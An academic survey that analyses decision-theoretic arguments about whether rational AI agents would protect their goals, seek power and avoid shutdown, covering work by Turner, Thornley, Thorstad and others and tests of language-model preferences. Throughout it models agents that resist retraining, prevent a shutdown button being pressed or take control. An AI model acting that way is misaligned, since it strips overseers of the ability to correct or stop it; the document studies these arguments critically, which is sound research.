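Suppose a random number from 1 to 100 decides the lottery. The number 1 pays nothing, numbers from 2 to 11 pay $5 million, and the rest pay $1 million. Before the agent chooses, someone offers to tell it whether the number is above 11. If it is, the lottery and the certain option both pay $1 million. If it isn't, the certain $1 million is worth 1 and the lottery is a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, so the agent takes the lottery. Listening would therefore give the agent the same chances as choosing the lottery now, which it values at 0.9901, so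 it prefers to take the certain million without listening.

Agents with imprecise credences can also be worse off after learning something. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that a coin landed heads, but its credence that a certain team won yesterday is a range from 0.1 to 0.9. It regards the coin and the match as unrelated, and it judges each act by its lowest expected utility across that range. A bet that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails is worth 5 to this agent, so it prefers the bet to a certain 4.

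Now a friend offers to tell the agent whether the two results "agree", meaning either heads and a win or tails and a loss. If they agree, the coin landed heads only if the team won, so the agent's credence in heads becomes the same range, from 0.1 to 0.9. If they disagree, the coin landed heads only if the team lost, which gives the same range. In both cases the lowest expected utility of the bet is 1, so the agent takes the certain 4. By its own standards, it would have been better off not listening. Ahmed and Salow note that Good's theorem fails under many decision theories for imprecise credences, although some may allow a weaker version of it.

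Both refusals assume sophisticated choice, since a resolute agent could listen and keep to its original plan.

Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample involves an ordinary expected utility maximiser with inexact eyesight. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance rules out every position except the true one and its two neighbours. The agent can bet that the number is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, the agent has no reason to make either bet. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so the agent bets on even and loses. The same thing happens at every other position, so an agent that looks first always loses 60 cents.

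This example works only if the agent can't tell exactly which three positions its glance has left open. If it could, it would know that the hand was at the middle one. Ahmed and Salow accept that this description of perception is controversial, and the example wouldn't apply to a machine that could read an exact record of its own observations.

They propose a replacement for Good's theorem that avoids the problems with inexact eyesight and risk weighting. They argue that a rational agent will make its *act* depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up. Someone who can't read the clock might program a computer to read it exactly and place the right bet, without learning the answer. This can't worsen the agent's options, because the agent can also program the computer to do the same thing whatever the answer is. In Tarsney's terms, the new set of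 options includes the old one. So agents have a more general reason to want their acts to fit the facts than to want knowledge, which is only the usual way to achieve that fit.

### Keeping or changing desires

An agent often changes its instrumental goals when it learns something. As Bostrom notes, the claim about goal preservation concerns only final goals, such as the chess robot's goal of playing chess.

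Gallow tests this claim with a small decision tree. An agent can keep its desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or it can change its desires so that it prefers a to b and therefore takes a. He distinguishes four outcomes because the agent might care whether its desires change as well as which prize it gets.

| | Gets a | Gets b |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its desires | Possible | Possible |
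| Changes its desires | Certain if it changes | Never happens |

If the agent keeps its desires, it gets whichever outcome in the top row it prefers, so it changes its desires only if it likes the bottom-left outcome more than both outcomes in the top row. Gallow concludes that an agent with randomly drawn goals is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If the utilities are independent draws from the same distribution, each of the three possible outcomes is equally likely to be best, so the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

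Suppose instead that agents care only about the prize. Half of the agents prefer a and are indifferent about keeping their desires, because they get a either way. The other half prefer b and strictly prefer to keep their desires. If the indifferent agents choose at random, 75% of all agents keep their desires.

This result hardly depends on whether similar outcomes have similar utilities, unlike the probability that an agent takes a ticket for a random prize. Let ρ now be the correlation between the utility of getting prize a with the old desires and the utility of getting it with the new ones. If the utilities follow bell curves, the probability of keeping the old desires is 67% when ρ is 0, 69% when it is 0.5 and 72% when it is 0.9. It approaches 75% as ρ approaches 1.

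Strong feelings about the change itself weaken the result. If the utility of ending up with changed desires varies ten times as widely as the other utilities, the agent keeps its desires only about 52% of the time. Most agents' choices then depend on whether they like or dislike being changed, which are equally likely in the model.

Keeping its desires has an advantage in this model because it leaves the agent with a choice. If there were ten prizes and changing still led to *a*, an agent with independent random utilities would keep its desires with probability 10/11. Gallow points out that the same mechanism makes agents wait in Take or Wait. The result therefore supports goal preservation only where an agent that changed its goals would lose control over what happens.

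### When changing goals pays

Gallow also gives a counterexample to the claim that *every* agent would protect its goals. An agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and at present it wants only to push the left one as often as possible. Pushing either button makes it want only to push the other one. If the agent will push three times, it best achieves its current goal by starting with the left button, which changes the goal but leads to two left pushes. Starting with the right button would preserve the goal for now but lead to only one.

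Other agents can also make changing a final goal worthwhile, as in Bostrom's example of adopting promise-keeping to win deals. Suppose the pi machine can calculate 2 million digits alone. A partner that can inspect its goals offers it enough computing power for 5 million, on condition that it later does some work that will reduce its total by 1 million digits. A machine whose only final goal is calculating digits would take the computing power and skip the work. The partner can see this, so it refuses the deal. If the machine first adopts keeping its promises as a final goal, the partner agrees, and the machine ends up with 4 million digits.

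Threats work in the same way. A machine that wants its 2 million digits to exist should accept a new goal if its owner will otherwise erase them and it has no better way to protect them. A resolute machine might be able to make the deal with its partner without changing its goals, since it would keep a promise that was part of its original plan. But the owner demands a change to the goal itself, so no promise about later behaviour would satisfy him.

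People sometimes choose such changes too. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. He suggests that this person may want to become someone who cares in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which necessarily involves the change.

### Judging the future by present or later goals

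So far, the agent has judged the results of a change by the goals it had beforehand. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan, Daswani and colleagues (2016) examine what happens without this assumption and distinguish three kinds of agent.

A *realistic* agent predicts how it would behave after a change and judges the results by its present utility function. A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but doesn't foresee that a change in its goals would change its behaviour.

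Suppose the pi machine's utility is 0.5 if it calculates 5 million digits and 0 if it calculates none. It can keep this utility function and calculate 5 million digits, or rewrite the function so that every outcome has utility 1. After the rewrite, it would have no reason to calculate anything and would stop.

| Kind of agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
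| Realistic | 0.5 | 0 | Keeps |
| Hedonistic | 0.5 | 1 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |

Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. The claim that rational agents protect their goals therefore assumes this kind of agent, as Gallow's model does.

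One could reply that only the realistic agent maximises expected utility in the ordinary sense. The hedonistic machine compares values from two utility functions, and the result depends on how each is scaled. If we multiply the machine's original function by 3, its ordinary choices stay the same, but keeping its goal now has a value of 1.5, so the machine no longer rewrites it. This is a good reason not to call the hedonistic agent a model of rational choice. But someone could still build such a system with utilities on a fixed scale, and the argument for goal preservation would not apply to it.

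### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, object that an agent can abandon a goal without any failure of means-end rationality, which requires an agent to take suitable means to the ends it *has*. Before it abandons the goal, the agent may be doing everything the goal requires. Afterwards, it no longer has the goal, so means-end rationality doesn't require it to pursue it. Someone who loses interest in learning the piano, for instance, isn't irrational for no longer practising. Whether they had good reason to lose interest is a question about which ends to have, and the argument for instrumental convergence is supposed not to depend on such questions.

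The best reply is that an agent often chooses whether its goal will change while it still has that goal. Bostrom accordingly says that the agent has a present reason to protect its goal. Suppose that at noon the pi machine can press a button that will delete its goal at one o'clock. It will calculate 2 million digits if it presses the button and 5 million if it doesn't. At noon it still wants digits, so pressing the button would serve its current goal poorly, even though it won't mind later.

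If the machine drops its goal in the act of deciding, then the old goal didn't guide the decision, so a model of an agent that maximises digits doesn't describe what happened.

The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that rationality alone keeps an agent's goals fixed. Expected utility theory takes the utility function as given and doesn't require an agent to have the same one tomorrow. If a goal fades, or someone else changes it without warning, the agent need not have made a mistake.

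An agent that foresees such a change can take precautions, but these use resources. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the pi machine will lose its goal at one o'clock, which would leave it with 2 million digits instead of 5 million. It can prevent this by spending time on a safeguard, which would mean computing half a million fewer digits. Without the safeguard it expects 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 million digits, and with it 4.5 million, so it should protect its goal. If the chance of losing the goal were only 0.1, it would expect 4.7 million digits without the safeguard and should take the risk.

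## Testing the claim that most agents would avoid being shut down

The pi machine would compute fewer digits if it were switched off, just as it would if it lost its goal. Tarsney derived the value of survival from a theorem about power by assuming that a surviving agent could bring about any outcome that its death would lead to. Two other lines of work deal with shutdown directly. One counts the goals for which staying on is better, while the other starts from conditions on an agent's preferences and uses no distribution over goals.

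### Counting visits to states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) develops the counting approach. It uses Markov decision processes with finitely many states and rewards discounted by γ. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor that leads to two places, x and y, where it can remain. If γ is 0.9, a visit on the next step counts as 0.9 of a visit, one on the step after that as 0.81, and so on.

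| Policy | Visits to start | Visits to corridor | Visits to off | Visits to x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Go to x and stay | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 |

Each row is a *visit distribution*. To find a policy's value, we multiply each state's visits by its reward and add up the results. If x has a reward of 2 and every other state has 0, going to x has a value of 16.2 and shutting down has a value of 0. The visit distributions don't depend on the rewards, so they describe what the agent could do regardless of what it wanted.

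Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s,

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the total an optimal policy would earn from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and the average is over the goal distribution. They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9, three states from their example have these values:

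| What the agent can do from the state | Power |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it is off | 0.50 |
| Stay, or visit a second state and come straight back | 0.59 |
| Stay, or move to a second state and stay there | 0.67 |

The last value is the average of the higher of two random rewards. The middle value is lower because an agent that prefers the second state can spend only half its time there.

### The two theorems

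These figures depend on the goal distribution. If the agent were certain to be rewarded only for being off, the off state would have the most power. To get a more general result, Turner and colleagues permute the rewards. They call an action better for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour that action as favour the alternative. For power, they permute a whole goal distribution in the same way.

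One set of options contains a *copy* of another if swapping the labels of states in pairs makes the second set a subset of the first, as in permuted inclusion.

The first theorem is that if the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much power for most goal distributions. The second theorem applies when the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, and the agent can reach the states that follow each action only by taking that action now. The first action is then optimal at least as often as the second for most reward functions. Both proofs apply the label swap to the rewards, which turns any reward function that favours the smaller set of options into one that favours the larger set, and no two functions produce the same one.

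Both theorems hold at every discount rate, but an exact copy is hard to find. Suppose the corridor has two states instead of one, for six states in all, and every state has a reward of 1 except one, which has 0. If the 0 is on the off state, the agent goes down the corridor. If it is on either corridor state, the agent shuts down to avoid passing through it. In the other three cases the agent is indifferent. The agent therefore prefers shutdown in two cases and the corridor in only one. This doesn't contradict the second theorem, because shutdown keeps the agent in one place from the first step, and no route down the corridor copies that. Thorstad takes the theorem to cover shutdown at every discount rate in an environment where a one-state corridor leads to each room, but the theorem's condition fails there for the same reason.

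For shutdown, Turner and colleagues rely on a version of their theorem for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Such an agent cares only about the states or cycles where it ends up, so corridors no longer matter. According to this version, which they call their main result, these agents tend to end up in larger sets of long-run possibilities. They infer that such an agent tends not to remain forever in any given state if it could remain in others. It might still pass through that state, as a robot might pause in the middle of a room. But an agent can't leave the off state, so to end up elsewhere it has to avoid being shut down at all.

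### Six ways to place three rewards

Counting the possible reward orderings in a small example shows where the tendency to avoid shutdown comes from. An agent can end up shut down, at x or at y, and these outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order.

| Off | x | y | Where the agent ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | x |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | y |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | x |
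| 1 | 2 | 3 | y |

Shutdown is best in two of the six orders. Compared with x alone, it has the higher reward in three orders and the lower reward in the other three. The agent usually stays on because staying on leads to two end states and shutting down leads to one. If staying on led to 99 end states, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the orders.

### Where the theorems stop

Chance can remove the tendency to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent that aims for x or y ends up at the other one 10% of the time, while shutting down always works. If the rewards are 100, 95 and 0, an agent that gets 95 for being off can expect at most 90 from staying on, so it shuts down. Shutdown is now best in four of the six ways to assign these rewards to x, y and being off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness of this kind makes their condition hard to meet.

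The result about shutdown also requires another state where the machine can stay, so cycles matter. If a machine that stays on has to alternate forever between working at x and charging at y, it gets the average of the two rewards. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, shutdown is best in four of the six ways to assign them to x, y and shutdown, because 9 is more than the average of 10 and 0. With rewards of 10, 1 and 0, it is best in only two.

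The theorem about choices also assumes that the agent can't reach one option after choosing the other. If the agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, the states have nearly equal power when γ is close to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. Modelling shutdown as permanent therefore exaggerates what a machine loses if people will switch it on again the next day.

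Another limit is that the theorems describe *optimal* policies. Turner and colleagues give an example of a state where the number of available actions has ten billion digits. Two of the actions lead to two different places, and all the others lead to a third. Their definition of power counts all three destinations as options, although no real agent would find the two rare actions. In practice, a real agent would have more power in a state with two destinations that were easy to reach.

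An optimal agent may choose an action that leads to less power. In another example from the paper, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with probability 1/3. Power measures how well the agent could do on average, while these probabilities depend only on which action is best for each goal. An option that is very valuable for a few goals can therefore raise a state's power without making the action that leads there optimal for most goals.

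### Agents that do not maximise

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They consider any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a reward function, and ask whether changing the settings redirects its choices. A procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some fixed permutation of its settings turns every choice of the first set into a choice of the second. If each setting that leads to the first set has n permuted versions that lead to the second, and no two of these versions are the same, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

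In the table of six orders, n is 2. An agent that always picked the *lowest* reward would also end up shut down in two of the six orders, so it too would count as avoiding shutdown. Retargetability makes the result much more general, but it also shows that the result has little to do with acting rationally.

A procedure is not retargetable if it always makes the same choice or can't learn to do anything else. Turner and Tadepalli give an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to leave the first room to find most of the treasure. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the room, so no choice of rewards can direct it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores better can fetch a key from the first room or a sword from another, depending on which earns more reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable,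 and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

The prediction can reverse depending on which settings we permute. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If we permute rewards attached to the moves, climbing down is best in only a fifth of cases, so the player usually dies. If we permute rewards attached to what is on the screen at the end, the player usually survives, because far more screens are possible if it lives. Turner and Tadepalli point out this difference and say their results seem less concerning for agents that are retargetable only over actions.

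### Goals that fit the training

Developers don't choose rewards at random, so it matters whether the tendency to avoid shutdown persists after training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only reward functions for which everything the agent learned to do in training is optimal. These functions can still differ in situations the agent didn't encounter in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end both fit what the agent learned to do. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

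Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or go on to other new states, none of which leads back to a state it saw in training. Since the training data doesn't constrain the rewards of these new states, permuting those rewards gives reward functions that fit the data equally well. If shutting down is optimal for one such function, the reward for being off, r, must be at least V times the reward for some other state x, where V is the discounted number of visits the agent could make to x. If V is above 1, r must be the larger reward. After we swap the two rewards, going to x is worth V × r, which is more than the agent now gets for shutting down.

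Each state that the agent can keep revisiting gives a different swap. If there are n such states and γ is high enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the functions in each group of permutations favour avoiding shutdown, ignoring ties. With three such states, the share is at least 75%.

This model counts the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in the earlier model the agent kept collecting it. This greatly changes the number of orders in which shutdown is best. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can reach x or y on the next step and stay there, so that V is 10. If the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, the agent gets at most 3 for shutting down, but it could get 20 by going to the place worth 2. Shutdown is therefore best in none of the six orders.

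If we subtract 4 from every reward, the rewards become −1, −2 and −3, and shutdown is best in all six orders because it ends the penalties. Subtracting 4 changes nothing in the earlier model, where the agent collects a reward at every step whatever it does. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative, and their result depends heavily on this assumption.

They also assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the functions that fit. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this ignores what agents learn from experience. Someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even though they have probably never faced that exact temptation. Capable AI systems likewise learn general features of situations and apply them to new ones.

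Thorstad is right to object to the equal probabilities, which Krakovna and Kramar themselves present as a simplification to relax. CoinRun supports him in one respect, since the agent generalised a simple goal and did not act as if each new screen had an unrelated reward. But it generalised the wrong goal, so the general features that carry over to new situations can differ from the ones the developers intended.

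### Shutdown and disempowerment

In his paper on instrumental convergence, Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. The first is that, as mentioned earlier, the premise shifts from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity. If an agent already planned to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would explain why we couldn't stop it, but the resistance doesn't show that the agent would have such a plan.

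One can object that the theorems cover more than shutdown. They apply to any choice where one option offers a copy of the other option's end states and more. Suppose an agent could reach 10 end states if it left people in control and 100 different ones if it took control. Reaching the best of the 110 would require taking control in 91% of permutations.

The reply shows that the method *could* reach Thorstad's stronger conclusion, but nobody has shown that the real choice resembles the one in the example. The example assumes that taking control always works, that it has no downside for the agent, and that the agent doesn't care what happens to people in the process. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say they do not yet understand when seeking power disempowers other agents.

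### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection is that a trivial change to the environment would remove the threat. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. The agent can never leave Dreamland, and nothing it does there affects the outside world. The states could be as harmless as counting different sheep.

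If Dreamland has ten states where the agent can settle and the outside world has two, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland in 10/12 (83%) of permutations. The argument that most agents avoid shutdown then implies that most agents would choose to retire to Dreamland and count sheep. Thorstad concludes that a defender of the argument must either accept that agents would behave this way, which gives developers an easy solution, or say that agents would regard all the sheep as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what they would do.

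A defender of the claim should take the second option and say more about goals. Developers build agents to affect the world outside Dreamland, so training is likely to produce goals about that world. An agent with such a goal values every state in Dreamland equally, however many there are. There are then only three distinct values again, for Dreamland, x and y. Dreamland is best in a third of the possible orders, so the agent still usually stays outside.

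Thorstad has some sympathy with this response but rightly thinks it abandons the original style of argument. The defender now relies on a claim about which differences agents care about, and that same choice of description affects any count of goals. Dreamland therefore shows that the number of states is not evidence by itself, though it doesn't show that a trained agent would accept being switched off.

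### Goals the agent might have had

The third objection is that we can't infer what a particular agent will do from facts about permuted goals. Thorstad imagines an agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state a value of 2 or less. Most ways of shuffling these values among the states would make the agent avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it actually has, so it will shut down.

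The natural answer is that we don't know which values an agent will have before we train it. If a slightly different training run could have produced one of the other goals, an agent that accepts shutdown does so only by luck, and we should expect many others to resist. Thorstad replies with the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. A different upbringing would not easily have reversed these values, and the fact that he could also blackmail or murder her doesn't make him more likely to harm her.

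We can model the dispute as a mixture of two cases. With probability w, training produces a goal that accepts shutdown. Otherwise, the agent's goal assigns different rewards in random order to the off state and n other end states. Overall, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is (1 − w) × n/(n + 1).

| Probability w | 2 other end states | 99 other end states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 99% |
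| 0.5 | 33% | 49.5% |
| 0.95 | 3.3% | 4.95% |

If w is 0.95, no number of extra end states can raise the probability above 5%. So Thorstad is right that the number of bad options matters little for an agent with reliable training. But his example assumes a good upbringing, and the theorems don't determine whether w is 0.95 or 0.05. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In an earlier paper, Thorstad replies that this difficulty needs a separate argument.

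### From preferences to the shutdown button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about why it is difficult to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In the first, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The second option lowers the probability that the button will be pressed, and the third raises it. Thorstad sets out six conditions for the theorem.

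| Condition | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|
| Menu-independence | Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available |
| Transitivity | The same as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem |
| Monotonicity | It likes a higher chance of the better of two lotteries |
| Indifference to shifts | It doesn't care if probability moves between lotteries it is indifferent between |
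| Backward induction | It predicts its own later choices and plans around them |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | It cares about what results, and not about whether it tried to influence the button |

The conclusion is that if the agent prefers the lottery it expects when nobody presses the button to the one it expects when somebody does, it will reliably try to keep the button from being pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to get the button pressed.

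Suppose the pi machine will calculate 5 million digits if it stays on and 2 million if someone presses the button. The probability of a press is 0.5 if the machine does nothing, 0.1 if it tries to prevent one and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. Its expected total is 3.5 million digits if it does nothing, 4.7 million if it tries to prevent a press and 2.3 million if it tries to cause one, so it tries to prevent one. It would still do so if the attempt reduced its total by any amount less than 1.2 million digits.

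The theorem assumes less than expected utility theory does, since it doesn't require continuity or an agent that can compare every pair of lotteries. It doesn't show how many agents prefer to stay on, because an agent that finds its existence painful and presses the button also satisfies the conditions.

Thornley's results also involve how finely an agent discriminates among its options and how patient it is. In another version of *The Shutdown Problem*, he says that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the button. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 on every later step while it stays on and nothing after shutdown, and it can give up some reward now to prevent a shutdown that would otherwise be certain. The later rewards are worth 1 in total with a discount factor γ of 0.5, 9 with γ at 0.9, and 99 with γ at 0.99. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal and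 technical means of stopping AI agents, describes the result as a trade-off, because patience and fine discrimination also make an agent useful.

### What a request to stop changes

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what happens when people ask an agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat whatever it has found in the street than drop it, but it would rather drop it when asked than disobey. We can't predict from the dog's unconditional preference what it will do when Thorstad asks it to drop the food.

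A request to shut down can also change an agent's beliefs. Suppose continuing with a plan has a utility of 10 for an agent if the plan is safe and −100 if it is disastrous, while shutting down has a utility of 0. The agent's credence that the plan is disastrous is 0.05, so continuing has an expected utility of 4.5. It thinks people would ask it to shut down in 90% of disastrous cases and 5% of safe ones. After a request, its credence in disaster rises to about 0.49, and the expected utility of continuing falls to about −44. The agent now prefers to shut down, and by Thornley's own theorem it would help bring about the shutdown.

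But if an agent doesn't mind the disaster, it values continuing at 10 in either case, and the request gives it no reason to stop. Thorstad accepts that defenders of the argument could assume such an agent. He thinks they would then have to show that trained systems will care so little about human preferences, which is a much stronger claim than that these systems will sometimes fail to do what we want.

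An agent that cares about respecting requests would also violate the sixth condition, since it would mind having tried to interfere with the button after people asked it to stop. Thornley argues that this aversion would be difficult to train. Thorstad replies that we would need to train the aversion specifically only if the agent were already inclined to ignore us. His reply assumes that respect for people carries over to the button, which again depends on what agents learn. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, change the model in a related way by letting the agent defer to a person, which they say the standard setup leaves out.

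### When the agent has no preference about shutdown

The theorem applies only when the agent prefers one of the two lotteries, so designers might try to make it indifferent between them, but this is hard to maintain if its preferences are complete. Suppose the pi machine is indifferent between being switched off after 2 million digits and staying on for 5 million. If it prefers 6 million digits to 5 million, transitivity implies that it prefers staying on for 6 million to being switched off after 2 million. It would then try to prevent a press whenever it expected 6 million, and to cause one whenever it expected only 4 million. An agent that distinguishes more finely between amounts will be indifferent less often.

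An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid this. If it has a preferential gap between the two lotteries, raising 5 million to 6 million need not make it prefer to stay on. One proposal is that an agent should have preferences only between histories of the same length. It would then want as many digits as possible whether its run was short or long, but would not prefer either length to the other.

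An agent with a gap in its preferences could still prevent the button from being pressed, because nothing in those preferences forbids it. But suppose preventing a press would leave the agent with half a million fewer digits, whether the run turned out short or long. If the agent also avoids any option that leaves it worse off at every length, it won't prevent the press. An agent with complete preferences would prevent it if it valued the longer run enough.

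Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents along these lines, rewarding them for choosing randomly among the possible lengths of a game and for collecting as many coins as they could within each length. He objects that these agents give up too much. If an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game or 9 in a long one, picking the length at random gets it 5 on average, although it could always have had 9. Thorstad compares it to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail.

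This is a drawback, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge. With two possible run lengths, the agent never loses more than half of what it could have collected, but with ten, nine of them nearly worthless, it could lose about 90%. However, the loss arises only when the agent can affect how long it runs, and in the shutdown problem designers don't want it to do that.

### What the two routes assume about goals

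The two routes make different assumptions about what agents want.

| | Counting permuted rewards | Conditions on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent values | States, or where it ends up in the long run | Whole histories, whether or not it tried to influence the button |
| Goal distribution | None for the count, but reading it as a probability requires equally likely permutations | None |
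| Missing comparisons | Not allowed, since rewards put every option on one scale | Allowed |
| What favours staying on | More end states are available to an agent that is on | The agent prefers what it expects if it stays on |
| Result | At least as many permutations favour staying on | An agent with a preference acts on it |

Neither route allows the agent to care about the act of resisting shutdown. In the first, two policies that lead to the same states have the same value, whatever actions the agent takes to reach them. In the second, the sixth condition rules out such concerns directly. Both models therefore exclude an agent with a strong enough aversion to interfering with its own shutdown, and they do not show whether training could produce one.

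The first route also complements the second, because Thornley's first theorem doesn't establish how often agents prefer to stay on, and the count of six orders gives one answer. Suppose each of the six agents can affect whether someone presses a button that would turn it off, and will go to whichever of x and y it prefers if nobody presses it. The four agents that rank x or y highest try to prevent a press, and the two that rank being off highest try to cause one.

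All six agents try to prevent or cause a press of the button, so all of them fail Thornley's second requirement. Thorstad drops the part of that requirement about causing a press, since he sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages its own shutdown when it would otherwise cause a catastrophe. By his standard, only the four that try to prevent a press could fail, and only if they did so when their actions would lead to catastrophe.

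## Checking whether a real AI system fits the model

The earlier example specified the preferences of its six agents, which chose between being off, x and y. With a real AI system, a tester has to find out whether it has stable preferences at all, and whether it meets the other assumptions behind a result. Most of the evidence so far concerns language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

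### Five checks

| Check | What failure looks like | Results that lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have stable preferences over outcomes? | Its rankings change with the question, or have no effect on what it does | All results that give it a single utility function. If only the spacing of its utilities is unstable, results about risk lapse, but results about certain outcomes may survive |
| Does it have usable credences? | Its probabilities for an event and its opposite don't add up to 1, or evidence doesn't change its choices | Good's theorem, and any threshold for taking a risk |
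| Does it plan far enough ahead? | It judges a step without regard to what the step leads to | Results about keeping options open, gaining power and protecting goals, and Thornley's theorem |
| Which process produced its goals? | Training favours some goals and rules out others | Probabilities that treat all outcomes alike, such as the 2/3 chance of avoiding shutdown. Results that hold for every goal survive |
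| Does it face the decision in the model? | It lacks one of the acts, shutdown is temporary, or its instructions change what the acts achieve | The result for that decision |

A system that fails a check doesn't refute the theorem, which only ever covered agents that pass.

A system can also fit the model in some situations but not others. Bales suggests that a system may approximate an expected utility maximiser mainly in situations that resemble its training, because that is where developers apply their effort. Testing a system on everyday tasks may therefore reveal little about how it would choose if it could take over its own power supply, a situation that training rarely includes.

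### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for stable preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented pairs in both orders, sampled the answers repeatedly, and calculated the proportion that favoured each outcome.

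They then searched for utilities that would reproduce these proportions. To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below z. If the averages are 1 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 73% of the time.

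The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. This is some evidence against Bales's tentative suggestion that more intelligent agents may be less consistent because they draw finer distinctions and so have more preferences to keep in order. But every model judged the same 500 outcomes, so more capable models had little opportunity to show any extra distinctions they draw.

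A model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap, which matters for the theorems about shutdown. If it picks each option half the time, it may be indifferent, have a gap, or always pick whichever option comes first. A tester can check for this order effect by looking at the two orders separately, then tell indifference from a gap by improving one option slightly, as in the Fabergé egg example.

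Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether rewording changed the results. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the phrasing and relabelled the options. For the two models they report on, GPT-4o and its smaller version, the fitted utilities stayed strongly correlated, which suggests that the broad rankings are stable. But the list runs from a kayak to an asteroid strike. Over a range that wide, two sets of utilities can be highly correlated and still disagree about many pairs of similar value, and a prediction about shutdown may depend on one of those pairs.

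### When different questions give different utilities

A harder test is to ask for the same utilities in two ways. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) did this with six models in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, using choices among flights, apartments and hotels. Each model read a description of a person's tastes and estimated the most that person would pay for an item. In separate questions, it compared two priced offers and estimated how much the price of one would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

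Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $200 for room X, which costs $150, and up to $260 for room Y, which costs $180. The person would gain $50 from X and $80 from Y, so the price of Y could rise by $30 before they were indifferent between the rooms. If its direct estimate of that price increase is $10, the two methods disagree by $20. Asking each question a thousand times would average out random variation in the answers, but not a consistent disagreement like this one.

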